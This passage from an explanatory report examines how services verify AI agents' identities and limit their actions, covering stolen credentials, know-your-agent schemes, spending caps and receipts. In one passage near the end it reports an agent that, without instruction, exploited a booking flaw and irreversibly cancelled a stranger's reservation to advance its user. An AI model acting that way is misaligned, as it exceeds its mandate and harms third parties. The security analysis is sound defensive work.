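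The theft column is almost empty, so a shop that raises its registration fee usually can't tell when the fee stops deterring attackers. The only market price in that column is World's, from 2023. The price of a stolen identity also depends on what it can be used for. Someone who wants a thousand new-customer discounts can use any thousand accounts, while the Binance thieves needed the authority of particular engineers and spent months getting it.

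Some services avoid the problem by refusing all agents, which shifts the burden to their customers. Two of Canada's largest banks, RBC and BMO, don't let outside AI agents into online banking. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026), RBC said it understood that the ban might disappoint the small portion of clients who use such tools. Any of those clients who find online banking hard to use without help could lose a lot.

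### A company's network and an open one

| | Inside a company | On an open network |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues identities | the company's identity provider | anyone, or an outside body that the verifier trusts |
| Who can revoke them | the company | the issuer, if there is one; a website can only block an identity on its own pages |
| Who can be punished | employees, and suppliers under contract | the operator or principal, if someone can find them and they can pay |
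| What the verifier knows beforehand | which agents exist, who owns them and what they may do | often nothing |
| How long misuse lasted before anyone stopped or reported it | 12 days from the first Drift thefts to the cancelled tokens; nine days from the Binance thieves' takeover of two developers' systems to the theft | two months for the false tip in Philadelphia; from June to September for the Medicare breach |

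A company has the advantage in the first four rows, but its advantage in detection is less clear. These few incidents became public because they were serious or embarrassing, so they can't show which setting detects misuse faster on average. They do show that a company's power to cancel an identity doesn't help until someone notices the misuse.

Regulators don't always need to identify each agent on an open network to punish wrongdoing, because they can act against the companies that offer agents to the public. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announces a joint statement by four British regulators on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Regulators can act more easily against a company like Meta than against someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server.

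The two settings also face different attacks. An open network has to guard against both false and stolen identities. Moltbook had both problems within days of opening, and charging for accounts would have reduced only the false identities.

Inside a company, a false identity is harder to get and less useful. Someone has to register it, and a thousand agents without permissions can read no more than one such agent can. An attacker gains more by taking over an identity that already has the right permissions, as the Drift and Binance thieves both did. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and keep its tasks within set bounds, rather than rely on a valid credential alone.

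### Three exceptions

Companies often don't control identities as tightly as the comparison assumes. If employees run agents that nobody has registered, or several agents share a key, the company doesn't know which agents exist. An unregistered agent usually works through an employee's account, so it is still using borrowed authority, and the company can at least find the employee. But false identities become a danger if an attacker gains control of the identity provider, because the attacker can then register new agents and give them permissions.

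Suppliers' agents are an exception because two companies share control. The customer can revoke the agent's access, but the supplier is in a better position to notice a break-in, as in the Drift theft. A company that connects fifty suppliers depends on all of them to protect its credentials, but it knows who they are and can sue them.

The third exception is in the opposite direction, since some services on the open internet control registration as strictly as an employer does. A bank checks who its customers are, which makes false identities hard to create, so its main problem with agents is borrowed authority. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major US banks are finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer has given the agent their login, which most banks' rules forbid. One executive said the bank struggles to distinguish agents that customers have authorised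 from agents that have gone rogue. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

The risk depends mainly on who controls registration, whether or not a company owns the network. Several organisations are trying to bring that control to parts of the open network. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, describes a government plan to issue identities so that the state can track decisions made by AI systems. A state can also punish forgers, which a payment company cannot do. If these systems make false identities expensive, attackers will probably steal or rent real ones instead.

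### When a company's agent meets a stranger

Suppose Maria's expense agent needs a missing receipt from a small hotel. Inside her company, the agent's certificate and its token, which names both Maria and the agent, are enough to identify it.

The hotel has no account with the company's identity provider, but it could fetch the provider's public key from company.example and confirm the signature on the token. That would show that whoever controls company.example vouches for this agent and for someone called Maria. The hotel can't see the company's list of approved programs, and it wouldn't know if the company had cancelled the agent a minute earlier.

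A fraudster could register company-expenses.example, set up an identity provider there and issue a token for another "Maria" with an equally valid signature. An identity that was hard to forge inside the company therefore proves little more to the hotel than control of a domain name, unless the hotel already knows the company or can trace the signatures back to an issuer it trusts.

Even within the US government, there is not yet a unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Agents' reputations are also inconsistent across blockchains. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation, although all the registries follow the same standard.

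The hotel can avoid the problem by emailing the receipt to the address Maria gave when she booked. If a fraudster asked for it, the receipt would go to Maria instead.

### Limiting the action

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) says some agents will sign their requests and carry a record of what their principal allowed. Others will work through the customer's own browser or phone, and the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals that it would if the customer were there. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence of who controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

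If an agent presents evidence, the service makes three checks before any action with serious consequences. It verifies the operator's signature, confirms that the principal's permission covers this exact action and that nobody has cancelled it, and then applies its own limits. If all three checks succeed, the service acts and sends the principal a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why.

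The limits are the part that still works when an agent brings no evidence. Loosemore suggests a spending cap, a fresh "are you sure?" to the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. For purchases, a simple formula shows how three of these work together. If the cap is *c* dollars a day, the customer notices the misuse after *t* days, and the service can reverse a share *r* of the spending, the customer loses at most

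*c* × *t* × (1 − *r*).

In an example with invented figures, the cap is $200 a day and the service can reverse 60% of the spending. A customer who reads the receipts and notices the spending after three days loses at most $240. A customer who gets no receipts and notices only when the monthly statement arrives after 30 days could lose $2,400. Receipts reduce the possible loss by 90% in this example, although they don't prevent any spending by themselves.

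Requiring confirmation can stop the purchase, as long as the agent can't confirm it. If the agent controls the customer's phone, a reply from that phone is weak evidence that the customer approved. AP2's separate approval screen addresses this. Services also have to ask for confirmation rarely, or people will stop reading the requests.

A limit on each account doesn't limit the total loss, because an attacker who controls a thousand accounts could cause a thousand times the loss, $240,000 in the example. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reputation score doesn't limit the amount at risk either. A shop that can't reliably count its customers' accounts would need an overall limit like AgentValve's, and would then have to turn away some honest orders on busy days.

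According to Mills, most US banks already limit agents to read-only access or are moving towards it, so an agent can look at an account but not move money. Banks have long given budgeting apps such as Quicken the same access. The limits have to cover every way into the bank, including call centres, which some agents have telephoned.

The caps and extra questions also burden honest customers who have never used an agent, because the service can't tell who is acting. A service could relax them for agents that identify themselves, which would give operators a reason to sign. Refusing unsigned agents could backfire. A diagram in Loosemore's briefing includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but a service can enforce that only where it recognises an agent. Operators who don't want to sign could switch to the customer's browser, where the service can't recognise their agents.

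Others use the same slogan to argue for stronger identification. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* describes a note urging regulators to require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. According to the note, fraud detection trained on human behaviour can't reliably recognise an agent that behaves abnormally.

The two approaches are compatible, and the note also favours signed limits on what an agent may do. Identification helps a bank find out who owes it money, which a spending cap can't do. But the identification rule would bind only operators who obey it or whom regulators can catch, while caps also restrain agents that hide. A service that can build only one at first should probably start with the limits.

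### Harms that these limits miss

A purchase can fall within every spending limit and still be one the customer didn't authorise. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the agent buys one anyway, the price is below any reasonable cap, and a shop probably wouldn't ask for confirmation. The receipt is a record of the purchase, but it doesn't settle who pays. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer had authorised.

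Read-only access protects a customer's money, but an agent that reads five years of bank statements can pass them on, and the bank can't undo that disclosure. Payments can be just as hard to reverse, as the Binance theft showed. If a service can't reverse an action, the cap has to be low enough for the service to bear the whole loss.

Limits that protect an agent's principal may not protect strangers. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, describes an agent trying to make a booking for its user. The booking system did not check whether users were allowed to cancel other people's reservations. The agent tested this flaw by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, then moved its own user up. Nobody had told it to remove anyone, and the cancellation was irreversible.

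A spending cap would not have helped because the agent spent nothing. The user, if asked to confirm, might have gladly accepted a better place on the list. The receipt would have gone to the wrong person. The system needed an ordinary authorization check that let people cancel only their own reservations, which would have stopped a human too.

Requests that are reasonable individually can cause harm in large numbers. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The published cases of this kind involve people and their representatives using AI, not agents acting alone. Each objection may come from a real taxpayer with a right to object, so neither identification nor a limit of one objection per person would reduce the workload, and a lower limit would take away a legal right. Loosemore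 accepts that Know Your Agent won't solve this and recommends that organisations find better ways to measure and handle AI-assisted submissions.

Mistakes are also hardest to put right in public services. A shop can refund a pair of shoes, but if an agent mistakenly withdraws someone's application for housing benefit, that person may lose their home before an appeal succeeds. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) argues that the rules for agents in public services should not become a subset of the rules for shopping, and criticises the British government for not having published a position. Loosemore thinks early payment systems suggest that signed instructions, restricted payments and proper records can work together, but leaves open whether the same approach would work for benefits, health, housing and complaints.
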